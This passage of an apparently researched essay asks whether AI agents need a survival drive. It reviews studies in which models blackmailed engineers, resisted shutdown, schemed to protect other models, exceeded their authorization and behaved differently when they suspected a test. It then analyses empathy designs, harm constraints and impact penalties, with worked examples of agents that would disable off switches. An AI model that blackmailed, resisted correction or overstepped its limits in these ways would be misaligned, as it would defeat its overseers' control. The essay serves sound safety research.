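A better-known set of tests gave models both a threat and a way to stop it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison describes how Anthropic, which makes Claude, let a model read emails from a fictional company. The model could infer from them that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail the engineer. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues extended this work to 16 models and found similar behavior in models from other developers.

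The models often explained this behavior by their goals, though it looks like fear of death. In one version, the model's goal was to serve American interests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that chose blackmail often reasoned that being decommissioned would prevent them from pursuing this goal.

The wording of the instructions seems to have mattered a great deal. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes the commentator Wyatt Walls, whose own test suggested that the self-preservation depended on a single line in the system prompt about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Walls thought the hint in the line was fairly obvious, but he also found it worrying that one line could have such an effect, since many real prompts will be badly written.

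*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. The team found that earlier results came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the model's goal. Without such language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. The team also found that companies almost never use such language, which makes Walls's worry less pressing but doesn't remove it. If a company runs a million agents and one prompt in 10,000 includes such language, 100 agents will still receive it.

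*SchemeArena* (2026) also found that giving agents a long-term goal was the strongest driver of scheming, but some agents schemed without one, so an emphasised goal is not the only possible cause. In a peer-preservation study that Kahn describes, the prompts did not stress any goal. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of runs, but in 31% when it had information that another AI model was present.

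If models resist shutdown mainly because they are determined to finish a task, developers should be able to reduce that resistance without removing any fear. Chin notes that researchers at Palisade, which ran the 100,000 shutdown trials, suspect that this determination comes from training on math and coding problems, which rewards models for getting results. A newer test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that the tendency can change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorization in 48% of difficult or impossible tasks, while the GPT-6 Astra model did so in none. The test measured overreach rather than resistance to shutdown, but this kind of overreach would also lead an agent to work around a shutdown order.

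### Learning to fear death from text

Language models could also have picked up self-preservation from their training text. Masumori and Ikegami think it comes from human writing in general, because people constantly write about resources, danger and staying alive. If they are right, the models have already acquired animal caution indirectly, through human writing.

Anthropic puts more weight on stories about AI. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. The first was that Anthropic's training in good conduct might have accidentally encouraged it, and the second was that it might have carried over from the rest of the model's later training. The third was that the safety training had too few examples of an AI acting on its own with tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned from text about how an AI behaves in a dramatic situation. They now believe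 the third explanation is largely right and that science fiction is the most likely source.

One experiment changed the name of the AI in a test about sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often as Claude, and considerably more often under other names. Its safety training had taught it how Claude behaves, and this apparently carried over less well to other characters.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

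This is good evidence that training text affects how a model responds to a threat. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the problem, because stories about good conduct might help whatever the cause. A more direct test would be to remove stories about rebellious AI from the original training text and check whether the blackmail disappeared, but that would mean retraining a large model from scratch.

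Researchers have also produced the opposite effect. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short answers that presented the model's continued operation as worth preserving. One answer said that the model was not alive in the biological sense, but that shutting it down would destroy accumulated context and unfinished work. The trained models made similar arguments in longer conversations about shutdown and replacement. Text can therefore teach a model to argue for its own survival, but the researchers chose this text for that purpose, so the result doesn't show that ordinary writing has the same effect.

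Later training may also contribute. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires that Perez and colleagues gave to language models in 2023, in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. A stated preference doesn't prove a motive, and those models are now very old.

A model imitating a character who wants to live may have no wish to survive once the scene is over, unlike a mouse, which is afraid of predators wherever it meets them. This difference does little to protect the people affected, because a model with access to a company's email can send a threat whether it is afraid or only playing a part.

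### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness means a model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. It can distort the results in either direction.

Gemini may have resisted shutdown more in the math test because it suspected that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The Google DeepMind researchers examined the runs in which Gemini had been told in advance to accept shutdown but did not comply at once. In 89% of them, its reasoning mentioned that the message might be part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that the game will end if you pick up the key. A player might well assume that the puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

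A more common worry is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. The Jerusalem Post reports that models in the blackmail tests behaved more dangerously when they concluded the situation was real. Migliarini and colleagues told two versions of Qwen3 that they were being evaluated. The self-preservation rate of the version that reasons at length fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the version that answers without such reasoning did not improve. So longer reasoning may reduce the bias partly because it helps a model work out what the testers want.

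More realistic tests are one remedy. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark tasks scored about 0.95 or higher out of 1. The real developers' sessions scored 0.79 even with the shutdown request included, about the same as ordinary records of real use (0.81). Non-compliance was no higher in these sessions than on Terminal-Bench 2, so there is no sign that the models complied on the benchmarks only because those looked like tests. But the tasks differed in other ways too, and the scores don't measure whether the tested models themselves detected an evaluation.

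Training can also make a test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on situations very similar to the blackmail tests improved its results there but not its behavior on broader checks. More general training, in which Claude advised people on their ethical dilemmas, improved the test results just as much with far less data, and also improved its behavior on the broader checks. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original tests but don't treat this as a guarantee of safety elsewhere.

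The problem persists in newer models. According to Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accordingly warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the blackmail tests and one other study of self-preservation, both on models from mid-2025 or earlier. They rate the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of self-preservation. The blackmail tests left models with no harmless way to preserve their goals, and neither study could rule out that the models were role-playing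 or simply following instructions.

That rating seems fair for self-preservation in general, but the evidence for a survival drive in the strict sense is even weaker. The clearest tests for such a drive remove every other reason to stay on, and in the Google DeepMind experiment, models that had finished their work always complied with shutdown. Unfinished work explains most of the resistance to shutdown, but imitation and role-play probably explain more of the blackmail and the violence in Sugarscape than unfinished work does.

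Nearly all these tests measure resistance after a threat or a request has arrived. Uuk and colleagues note that neither study they reviewed covers quieter methods, such as a model hiding what it can do or gathering resources in advance. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work, because a model that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would count as fully compliant.

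## Whether protecting others requires a drive to survive

Current language models show little sign of a survival drive, so a designer who wants a cautious agent could leave one out. Some researchers think this would be a mistake. They argue that an agent with nothing of its own at stake cannot care about harm, and that a machine has to be vulnerable before it will protect anyone else. If they are right, people who want a protective machine will have to accept some risk that it also resists being switched off.

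### The case for vulnerable machines

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Man and Damasio think that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have a goal of its own, self-preservation, as living things do, in addition to the goals its engineers give it. Animals preserve themselves through *homeostasis*, keeping body temperature, energy and other internal states within the limits they need to live. Their feelings reflect how well this is going. Man and Damasio propose robots that would regulate themselves in a similar way and might acquire something like feelings.

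The argument then moves from the machine's own condition to that of other people:

1. A machine that has to keep itself within limits has states that are good or bad for it.
2. It develops something like feelings about those states, so harm matters to it.
3. If harm to other people produces similar feelings in it, their harm matters to it too.
4. It therefore acts to prevent that harm.

Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, explains why Damasio doesn't want to leave feelings out of AI. Human sociopaths learn to read other people's emotions and respond as expected, but they feel little concern, and their skill does little to stop them from hurting people. Developers who train a language model to recognize distress and reply sympathetically may be producing something similar. Damasio wants an AI to plan as though harm to others were happening to itself. *Not just for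 therapy chatbots* similarly argues for giving AI affective empathy, which means sharing feelings rather than just recognizing them. Clinical psychopaths are about 1% of the population but 15–25% of prisoners.

A good reason to take this seriously is that designers can't list every danger in advance. Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, tells Crable that a model flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated will also do harmful ones. A robot that looks after an old man at home will come across dangers nobody listed, such as a loose rug or a new medicine that makes him dizzy. If it minds when he gets hurt, it has a reason to watch for all of them.

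*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that an agent should be unable to ignore its stakes. A later instruction can override a language model's statement that its energy is low, but a flat battery stops an agent regardless of its instructions.

### Where the argument could fail

A thermostat keeps a room within limits and presumably feels nothing. Man and Damasio claim only that homeostasis might lead to something like feeling under certain conditions, which is still a hypothesis. The battery example doesn't support it much, because a flat battery stops a robot whether or not the robot feels anything. For operators, it is also an odd advantage that no instruction can override the agent's concern for itself, because they may need to override it to turn the agent off.

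Some biological evidence suggests that empathy can build on an agent's own feelings. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, found brain cells that respond both when a rat is in pain and when it sees another rat get a shock. When the researchers deactivated this region, rats froze less when they saw another rat get shocked, but they froze as much as usual at a sound they had learned to fear. So rats seem to use some of the same cells for their own pain and for others' pain.

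But an animal can have feelings of its own without this link. Crable points out that sociopaths, unlike current AI systems, fear repercussions for themselves. They are as mortal as anyone else, so vulnerability is not enough to make someone care about others.

Man and Damasio seem to accept this. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), they think feeling robots would not be dangerous if the robots also had empathy, and they suggest two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". If designers have to add empathy separately, it is fair to ask what the robot's concern for its own condition contributes.

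Even an agent with empathy may not help others. An agent distressed by somebody's suffering can relieve its own distress by helping, but also by leaving the room or switching off its microphone. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) raises the worse possibility that robots that felt pain, and so in effect had a survival instinct, might try to eliminate whatever caused the pain, including the people who had wanted empathy from them.

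Damasio's AI, as Crable describes it, has a similar weakness. It would treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them balanced. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. But designers have to decide which actions count as bad, so they are choosing a penalty, as they would for any other agent. Calling the variables "health" doesn't make the agent care about people. It could keep the variables steady by avoiding harm or by tampering with the measurements.

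### Helping others to keep one's options open

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to derive care for others from vulnerability instead of adding it. Their agent is mortal in the sense that it can enter states from which it cannot recover. It tries to maximize its *empowerment* to avoid those states for as long as possible. Empowerment is roughly the range of futures the agent can bring about through its own actions, so it is zero once the agent is dead.

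Other agents can widen or narrow that range, so a mortal agent often does well to cooperate with them and keep them in good condition. Christov-Moore and colleagues also think the boundary of the self is flexible. An agent may come to treat others as part of itself if it can predict and coordinate with them. Because an agent can't learn from a mistake that destroys it, it should be wary of drastic, irreversible actions in general.

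Much of the care in this account depends on other agents being useful. Eldercare is one job Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind. Suppose that helping someone takes 5 units of a robot's time and energy. The robot will help a neighbor who may later repair it, because he is worth 8 units to it, but not a bedridden patient who is worth 1. The robot's flexible self might expand to include her, but it is supposed to include those who are predictable and well coordinated with the robot, and a confused patient is neither.

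Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move around more, although the agent had no explicit objective to help. This happened when the agent was trying to maximize the variety of a representation that included the pet's states, so the pet's freedom already counted towards the agent's goal.

They acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share our priorities. This leaves out a third possibility, an agent with a stake in what happens to people but none in its own survival.

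The appeal to shared priorities is also least convincing for shutdown, where it matters most, because the agent's main priority is to keep its options open and shutdown closes all of them. Christov-Moore and colleagues define terminal states by what the agent itself can still do, even if outsiders could repair it, so a shutdown that people meant to reverse could also count as death.

### Two agents and one supply of food

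Kingson Man later tested part of the idea in simulation with Naoto Yoshida, who had earlier built the agent rewarded only for its chance of survival. In Yoshida and Man (2025), *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, each agent has a *drive* D, which measures how far its energy is from a set value. Its reward at each step is

r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

where β is a scaling constant. The agent gains when its drive falls, for example because it eats, and loses when its drive rises.

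The simplest task imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and its partner has none. Each is either well fed or hungry. A well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step, and a hungry one stays hungry until it gets food. At every step the possessor either eats or passes food to the partner. If either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row, the run ends.

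Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor. In two of them, they coupled its drive to the partner's:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

They trained each version 20 times:

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | yes | no | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | no | yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner was hungry |
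| Full empathy | yes | yes | Passed food more selectively, when the partner was hungry |

Only the two coupled versions kept both agents alive for long. This was also true when the agent with the food had to carry it along a corridor to a trapped partner, and in an open field where either agent could have an accident and need the other to feed it.

Yoshida and Man set the drive at −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, for a well-fed agent and −ln 0.05, or about 3, for a hungry one. Leaving out β, a hungry agent that eats gets a reward of about 2.94. If a well-fed possessor passes the food to a hungry partner, it accepts a 10% chance of becoming hungry itself, an expected loss of about 0.29. Without coupling it gets nothing in return, so it eats the food. A coupling weight of 0.5 gives it a reward of 1.47 from the partner's meal, so it passes the food. Over a single step, any weight above 0.1 would be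 enough.

The failure of cognitive empathy is therefore unsurprising. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, shows that eating is always best for a possessor concerned only with its own energy. The possessor could see that its partner was hungry but had no reason to act on that information.

With a weight of 0.5, the possessor still feeds itself first when both agents are hungry, because eating earns it 2.94 and passing the food earns it 1.47.

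In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) reproduced the result in a smaller system that can be worked out exactly. Here a meal was worth about the same to both agents. The agent with the food shared it only when the weight on its partner's distress was above about 0.91. At a weight of 0.95, it ended with 0.54 units of energy instead of 0.79, while its partner ended with 0.44 instead of 0.19. Cutting the coupling or feeding in a false signal of the partner's energy stopped the sharing.

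In Sanyal's corridor task, the possessor had to fetch food and carry it past a hazard. When living and moving used little energy, it did this at every nonzero weight tested, from 0.25 upwards. When conditions were harsher, it never helped, even at a weight of 1. Sanyal didn't try higher weights, so it is unclear whether the possessor put itself first or could not reach the partner in time.

Sanyal emphasizes that the planner scores only the agent's own predicted internal state and has no separate term for the partner's welfare. The distinction is slight, because one of the four quantities in the score is the agent's distress, which Sanyal defines to include the partner's. It almost disappears in Yoshida and Man's version, where the coupled reward is exactly the possessor's own reward plus half the reward it would get for looking after the partner.

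### Taking out the agent's own hunger

Yoshida and Man kept the possessor's own drive in the formula in all four experimental conditions, and Sanyal kept it as well. Their results show that an agent that already regulates itself will not help its partner in these tasks unless the partner's condition also counts. Neither study tested an agent that doesn't regulate itself, so the results don't show whether an agent has to do so before it can help.

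The obvious next experiment is to delete D_possessor and leave only D_partner. In the food-sharing task, the possessor would then have no reason to prefer eating. It could pass food at every step, but it would go hungry after about ten steps on average, and the run would end ten steps later. Yoshida and Man measured success by how long both agents stayed alive, up to 2,000 steps, so a possessor that gave away all its food would score poorly even though its partner never went hungry.

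The possessor also might not learn to eat for its partner's sake, because it is rewarded only when a drive falls. Once its partner is well fed, the possessor can gain no more reward, so it loses nothing when the run ends.

A fair test would have to change this. Suppose the possessor received a reward of 1 for every step on which its partner was well fed. It would earn about 20 before the run ended if it never ate, but could earn nearly 2,000 if it ate whenever it got hungry and otherwise passed food. It should then learn to eat, but only as a means of feeding its partner, so it should stop eating if the partner left.

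The experimenters could then compare this agent with one that kept both terms, especially in situations that neither had met in training. If Man and Damasio are right, the agent with no stake in its own survival should protect its partner less reliably in those situations. If it did just as well, that would be good evidence that the survival part of the template was unnecessary. The test would address the claim, although two simulated agents with a supply of food are very different from a robot in somebody's home.

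The same arithmetic shows that homeostasis differs from a survival drive. A well-fed possessor in the original experiment also loses nothing when the run ends, since it gets no reward for staying well fed. Its reward alone gives it a reason to eat when hungry but not to go on existing once it has eaten, though a trained network might still pick up other habits. Yoshida's earlier agent always had a reason to go on existing, because survival was its entire reward.

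Having internal states can also be useful without any motive to protect them. In a further experiment, the possessor could not see its partner's energy directly, only an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on energy in the same way for both agents. The possessor learned to decode its own expressions and applied what it had learned to its partner's. In the corridor, agents with coupling and a trained decoder kept both parties alive for an average of about 2,100 to 2,800 steps, compared with about 350 for agents that only observed the partner.

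This is a good argument for giving a machine a body somewhat like ours, because it may then understand better what hurts us. But the decoder uses the machine's internal states only as examples to learn from, so it would work equally well if the machine didn't mind being hungry.

### Bees, parents and damaged cells

Many animals protect others at the expense of their own survival. When a honeybee worker stings a mammal, her barbed sting catches in the skin and tears out of her body, and she dies. Workers rarely breed, so natural selection can favor this sacrifice under Hamilton's rule. The same worker avoids spiders while collecting nectar, so she is cautious about her own safety, but that caution doesn't stop her from defending the colony.

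Animal parents balance protecting their young against protecting themselves. A killdeer, a North American plover, drags a wing as if it were broken to lead a fox away from the nest. The bird puts itself in danger, but it also watches the fox and flies off before the fox can catch it. A robot that copied only the bird's self-preservation would abandon others when protecting them put it at risk.

A damaged cell goes further than either. If its DNA is beyond repair, the cell can start *apoptosis*, in which its own enzymes take it apart and neighboring cells clear away the remains. The trigger is the damage, the response is the cell's own destruction, and the loss it prevents is harm to the rest of the body, since cells that fail to die when they should can grow into tumors. Nobody supposes that the cell cares about the body or has to overcome a fear of death.

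As with a mouse's alarm, the motive behind these behaviors can differ from the function they evolved to serve. So although animal caution evolved in creatures that could die, it doesn't follow that every cautious system must be motivated by avoiding its own death.

A supporter of vulnerable machines could reply that bees, birds and cells all regulate themselves and can all die. This is true of every organism, so biology can't show whether something with nothing at stake would protect others. The examples support only the weaker conclusion that a protective response need not serve the protector's own survival. They also show that protection doesn't require caring in Damasio's sense. A cell protects the body without feelings, though it does so in a fixed way and couldn't keep an old man from tripping on a loose rug.

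### Sparing others pain

Rats are closer to what Damasio has in mind, because they have feelings and can choose. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) gave rats a choice of two levers that each delivered one sugar pellet. One lever was twice as hard to press as the other. Once a rat showed a preference for one lever, the researchers made that lever also deliver a one-second electric shock through the floor to a second rat in the next compartment.

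On average, the rats used their preferred lever less once pressing it hurt their neighbor. But only 9 of the 24 rats shifted by more than chance would explain, and those nine reduced their use by 25% to 80%. Other rats heard and saw their neighbors receive shocks at random, whichever lever they pressed, and did not change their preference. So the rats responded to the harm their own actions caused and not just to the other rat's distress.

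There was a limit to what the rats would give up. They still shifted to the harmless lever when it gave one pellet and the harmful one gave two, but showed no significant shift when the harmful one gave three.

Part of the experiment favors the case for vulnerability, because having been hurt seems to help a rat mind hurting another. The 24 rats had all received shocks beforehand. A group without that experience showed no significant shift overall, and only 2 of its 14 rats shifted individually. Deactivating the anterior cingulate cortex, where Carrillo and colleagues had found cells that respond both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's, also weakened the effect.

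However, remembering a shock is different from wanting to survive. The shocks did not kill the rats, and the rats were in no danger of another shock while they pressed the levers. An artificial agent might likewise need some experience of harm, or a good enough substitute such as examples of injuries, without needing a motive to keep itself running.

The rats' motive is also unclear. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues suggest that the other rat's cries may have revived memories of pain, and that the rats avoided the lever to spare themselves. Christian Keysers, who led the research group, says in Neuroscience News' *Rats avoid to hurt other rats* that nobody knows whether the rats were selfish or altruistic. *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* reports a separate series of experiments in which many of the rats' reactions to another rat's shocks could be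 called self-interested. The motive makes no difference to the second rat as long as avoiding the lever is the only way to stop the distress. It would have mattered a great deal if the first rat could have blocked out the cries, because a selfish rat could then have spared itself while the other was still being shocked.

Experiments on people show more directly that concern for others is not just a weaker form of concern for oneself. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) asked subjects to choose between less money with fewer painful electric shocks and more money with more shocks. The subject always received the money, but the shocks went either to the subject or to an anonymous stranger. Most subjects gave up more money to reduce the stranger's pain than to reduce their own.

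*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes the model that fitted these choices best. It has separate weights for pain to oneself and pain to the other person, and neither determines the other. Yoshida and Man's coupled agent gives its partner half the weight it gives itself, or 0.5. On the same scale, someone who would pay 10 pence to avoid a shock and 15 pence to spare a stranger one gives the stranger a weight of 1.5.

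The effect also appeared online, with imaginary shocks and money. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports that people chose fewer shocks and less money in 46% of trials when a stranger would be hurt and in 37% when they would be hurt themselves, so they chose the extra money more often than not in both cases.

Volz's *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* describes people's behavior as "egoistically biased altruism", so it would be wrong to conclude that people generally put others first. This is compatible with people refusing to profit from a stranger's pain, since that is different from accepting pain to do a stranger a favor. People may also have refused the money because they would have felt guilty, which would make the motive partly about themselves.

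All the subjects presumably wanted to go on living, so these experiments can't show that caring is possible without a survival drive. But they do count against the idea that an agent can only care about others by extending its concern for itself. If that idea were right, concern for others should not be stronger than concern for oneself.

### Maternal instincts

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI. He expects intelligent agents to pursue survival and control as subgoals whatever their designers intend, and he wants them to care about people as well. His model is a mother controlled by her baby, which he considers the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

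Maternal care is a better model than the agent that helps others to keep its own options open. A mother gets up at night for her baby even though the baby does nothing to keep her options open. Many mothers would risk their lives for their children, so for Hinton's purposes an agent can have a survival drive as long as its care for others is stronger.

A baby controls its mother only in a limited sense. It can get her to come, feed it and pick it up by crying, but it cannot stop her from doing something she thinks is good for it. She decides when it goes to bed, and she takes the scissors away even if it objects loudly. A baby also cannot dismiss its mother, and she would probably fight anyone else who tried to remove her. An AI with a mother's instincts might treat an order to shut down as a tantrum, or as a threat to the people in its care.

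Hinton has also suggested that such an AI would not want to lose its maternal instincts, because it would not want us to die. That is reassuring if the designers got the instincts right the first time. But if the AI's idea of looking after people included keeping them indoors to protect them from traffic, it would resist having this corrected for the same reason, since it would expect the correction to put people in danger.

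A mother's care is also selective. It evolved to protect her own offspring, and in many mammals a mother with young is more aggressive than usual towards strangers. A designer who copied the instinct would have to decide who counts as the child. An AI that felt maternal only towards its own users could be careless about everyone else, much as a self-directed robot is careless about bystanders.

Hinton's critics mostly objected to using the relationship between mother and baby as a model. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, thought it framed the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun saw the proposal as a simplified version of his own plan to hardwire objectives into AI systems. He would include empathy and submission to humans. Submission would fill the gap in Hinton's model, but it isn't part of how mothers relate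 to their babies.

A hired nanny is closer to what the operators of an AI system need. She may be fond of the children and would pull them out of a fire, but she normally goes home when their parents tell her to. If a parent came home drunk and wanted to drive the children somewhere, a good nanny might refuse to leave, out of concern for the children rather than for herself.

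## How to specify caution about harm to others

Suppose a drunk parent wants to drive the children somewhere and tells the nanny to go home. A nanny who stays to stop the parent is trying to prevent harm. A nanny who would refuse to drive drunk herself, but goes home when told, is only making sure that she doesn't cause harm. Both are cautious on the children's behalf, but only the first has a reason to resist being sent home.

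A designer can keep the trigger and response of animal caution but count harm to people as the loss, instead of harm to the agent. The designer still has to decide how the agent should protect people and specify this in a form that a machine can use.

### Preventing harm and not causing it

A *harm-prevention goal* is an aim to minimize the total harm in the world, whoever causes it. A *harm constraint* limits the harm that the agent's own actions may cause. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction about rights, which he regarded as *side constraints*. *Moral Goals vs. Side-Constraints* (2005) explains that someone who accepts a side constraint rules out any option that violates a person's rights. Someone who treats rights as a goal tries to minimize violations, and may commit one to prevent several others.

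The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) gives Nozick's example in which violating one innocent person's rights would stop a mob from violating many people's rights. The goal of minimizing rights violations favors doing so, but the side constraint against violating rights forbids it. Teaching notes from Pomona College discuss a sheriff who faces this choice. On Nozick's view, the sheriff may not kill the innocent person. He may save the others in some permissible way, but he doesn't have to.

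Suppose an AI agent that dispatches a city's ambulances causes 1 injury a day through its mistakes and prevents 3 that would otherwise happen. If its goal is to prevent harm, it has a reason to stay on, because shutting it down would mean 2 more injuries a day. If it had to injure a technician to block its shutdown, it would make up for that injury in half a day. An agent that prevented 300 injuries a day instead of 3 would have a reason about 150 times as strong, so the more useful an agent is, the more reason it has to resist shutdown.

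This agent doesn't care about its own existence and would let a better dispatcher replace it. It may be right that switching it off will lead to more injuries. But if it has overestimated how many injuries it prevents, it will use the same argument to resist the people who have noticed the mistake.

A constraint of zero injuries reverses the result. The agent causes 1 injury a day when it is on and none when it is off, so it can comply only by being off. But an agent with this constraint and no other aim has no reason to do anything, so its designers have to add a task to make it useful. If it earns 10 points for each day of dispatching and may cause at most 1 injury a day, it again has a reason to stay on, because staying on meets the constraint and earns 10 points, while being off earns nothing.

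The constraint still limits how the agent can resist shutdown. The agent has already caused all the injury it is allowed that day, so it can't hurt the technician as well. But it could hide the shutdown order or lie about its error rate, unless its designers count those as harms too.

The constraint also has to apply to what the agent does now, not to the total harm it causes over its lifetime. An agent told to minimize that total might hurt one person today to avoid hurting three by mistake tomorrow. Its goal would still be to prevent harm, but only harm it causes itself.

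### What counts as causing harm

A rule that limits the harm an agent causes needs a good definition of causing harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes two kinds. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it, while on the causal account, it harms her if it causes a harm.

Suppose a robot gives a patient the wrong drug a minute before a nurse would have made the same mistake. The patient would have been no better off without the robot, so the robot did no harm on the counterfactual account, but it did on the causal account. A designer would presumably want the causal account, because otherwise two careless robots could each be excused on the grounds that the other would have made the same mistake.

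A definition of harm also needs a standard of comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of utility. For example, a robot that brings a patient lunch every day but fails to do so today has harmed her if the default is that she has lunch, but has only failed to benefit her if the default is that she has none.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) finds the same ambiguity in the rule from Asimov's fiction that a robot may not, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. The rule could forbid causing harm by doing nothing, or it could forbid failing to help. On the second, broader reading, a harm constraint turns back into a harm-prevention goal. The ambulance agent would be responsible for the 3 injuries a day that follow its shutdown, so agreeing to shut down would break the rule.

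Ignoring omissions doesn't work either. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation harms the patient by doing nothing. The designer needs a *baseline*, a course of action that counts as harmless and with which the agent compares all others. The baseline might be handing over to a human dispatcher for the ambulance agent, or closing the wound for the surgical robot.

### Penalizing impact

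Designers can try penalizing the agent for changing things, so that they don't have to define harm. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) made the best-known proposal, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), in *Conservative Agency*. They reason that a serious mistake usually interferes with many goals at once. A robot that spills paint on a factory floor makes it harder to do anything that needs a clean floor. So if the robot preserves its ability to pursue a range of goals, it will probably also preserve its ability to do what its designers wanted, even if they described that goal badly.

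The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals as well as its task. The penalty for taking action a in situation s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could go on to collect if auxiliary goal i were its real goal. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task, λ sets the strength of the penalty and the scale is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅).

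Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where the robot can't get it out again, lowers the first to 4 and leaves the second at 10. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the push reduces the robot's reward by about 0.2.

Turner and his coauthors tested the method in five small grid worlds, with 30 auxiliary goals generated at random. Each grid offered a reward of 1 for the task and had a possible side effect that the reward didn't mention. In the off-switch grid, the run ended early unless the agent disabled the switch, and it could not finish its task without doing so. The best outcome was therefore to leave the switch alone and fail. The table shows which agents behaved well:

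| Agent | Didn't trap the crate | Didn't bump the person | Left the off switch alone | Didn't put the rescued vase back | Let the pallet through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, comparing with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, comparing with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
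| AUP, penalizing only losses of ability | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, without looking ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The third and fourth rows show how a badly chosen baseline can create problems. An agent that compares everything with the starting state has a reason to stop any change, including a pallet on its way to a person. An agent that compares everything with a world in which it never acted has a reason to undo its own work. In that world, the vase falls off a conveyor belt and breaks, so the agent rescues the vase, collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline. Full AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

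The off-switch case shows why the penalty uses absolute values. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes more able to pursue its auxiliary goals than if it had done nothing. A penalty for losses alone would not apply to this gain, whereas full AUP counts it as a large change.

The agent also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to be running, and each later step counts for 0.996 of the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 on that goal. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference between the two, which is only 1. If the agent instead compares disabling the switch with doing nothing until the shutdown happens, the penalty is about 250.

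The agent's survival affects the penalty even though no term in the formula refers to it, because the agent can't pursue auxiliary goals when it is off. The formula penalizes the agent for avoiding a shutdown that people are about to carry out, and also for switching itself off when nobody else is about to. This is roughly what an operator wants, but the penalty doesn't forbid these actions, so an agent with a valuable enough task would still disable the switch.

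The loss in the formula is a change in the agent's own abilities, which is only a proxy for harm to people. A software agent that leaks a patient's medical records may still be able to do everything it could before. An agent that minimizes its impact also does less good. Turner and colleagues count blocking the pallet as a mistake because they imagine workers going about their business, but if a runaway pallet were about to crush somebody, full AUP would give the agent the same reason to let it through.

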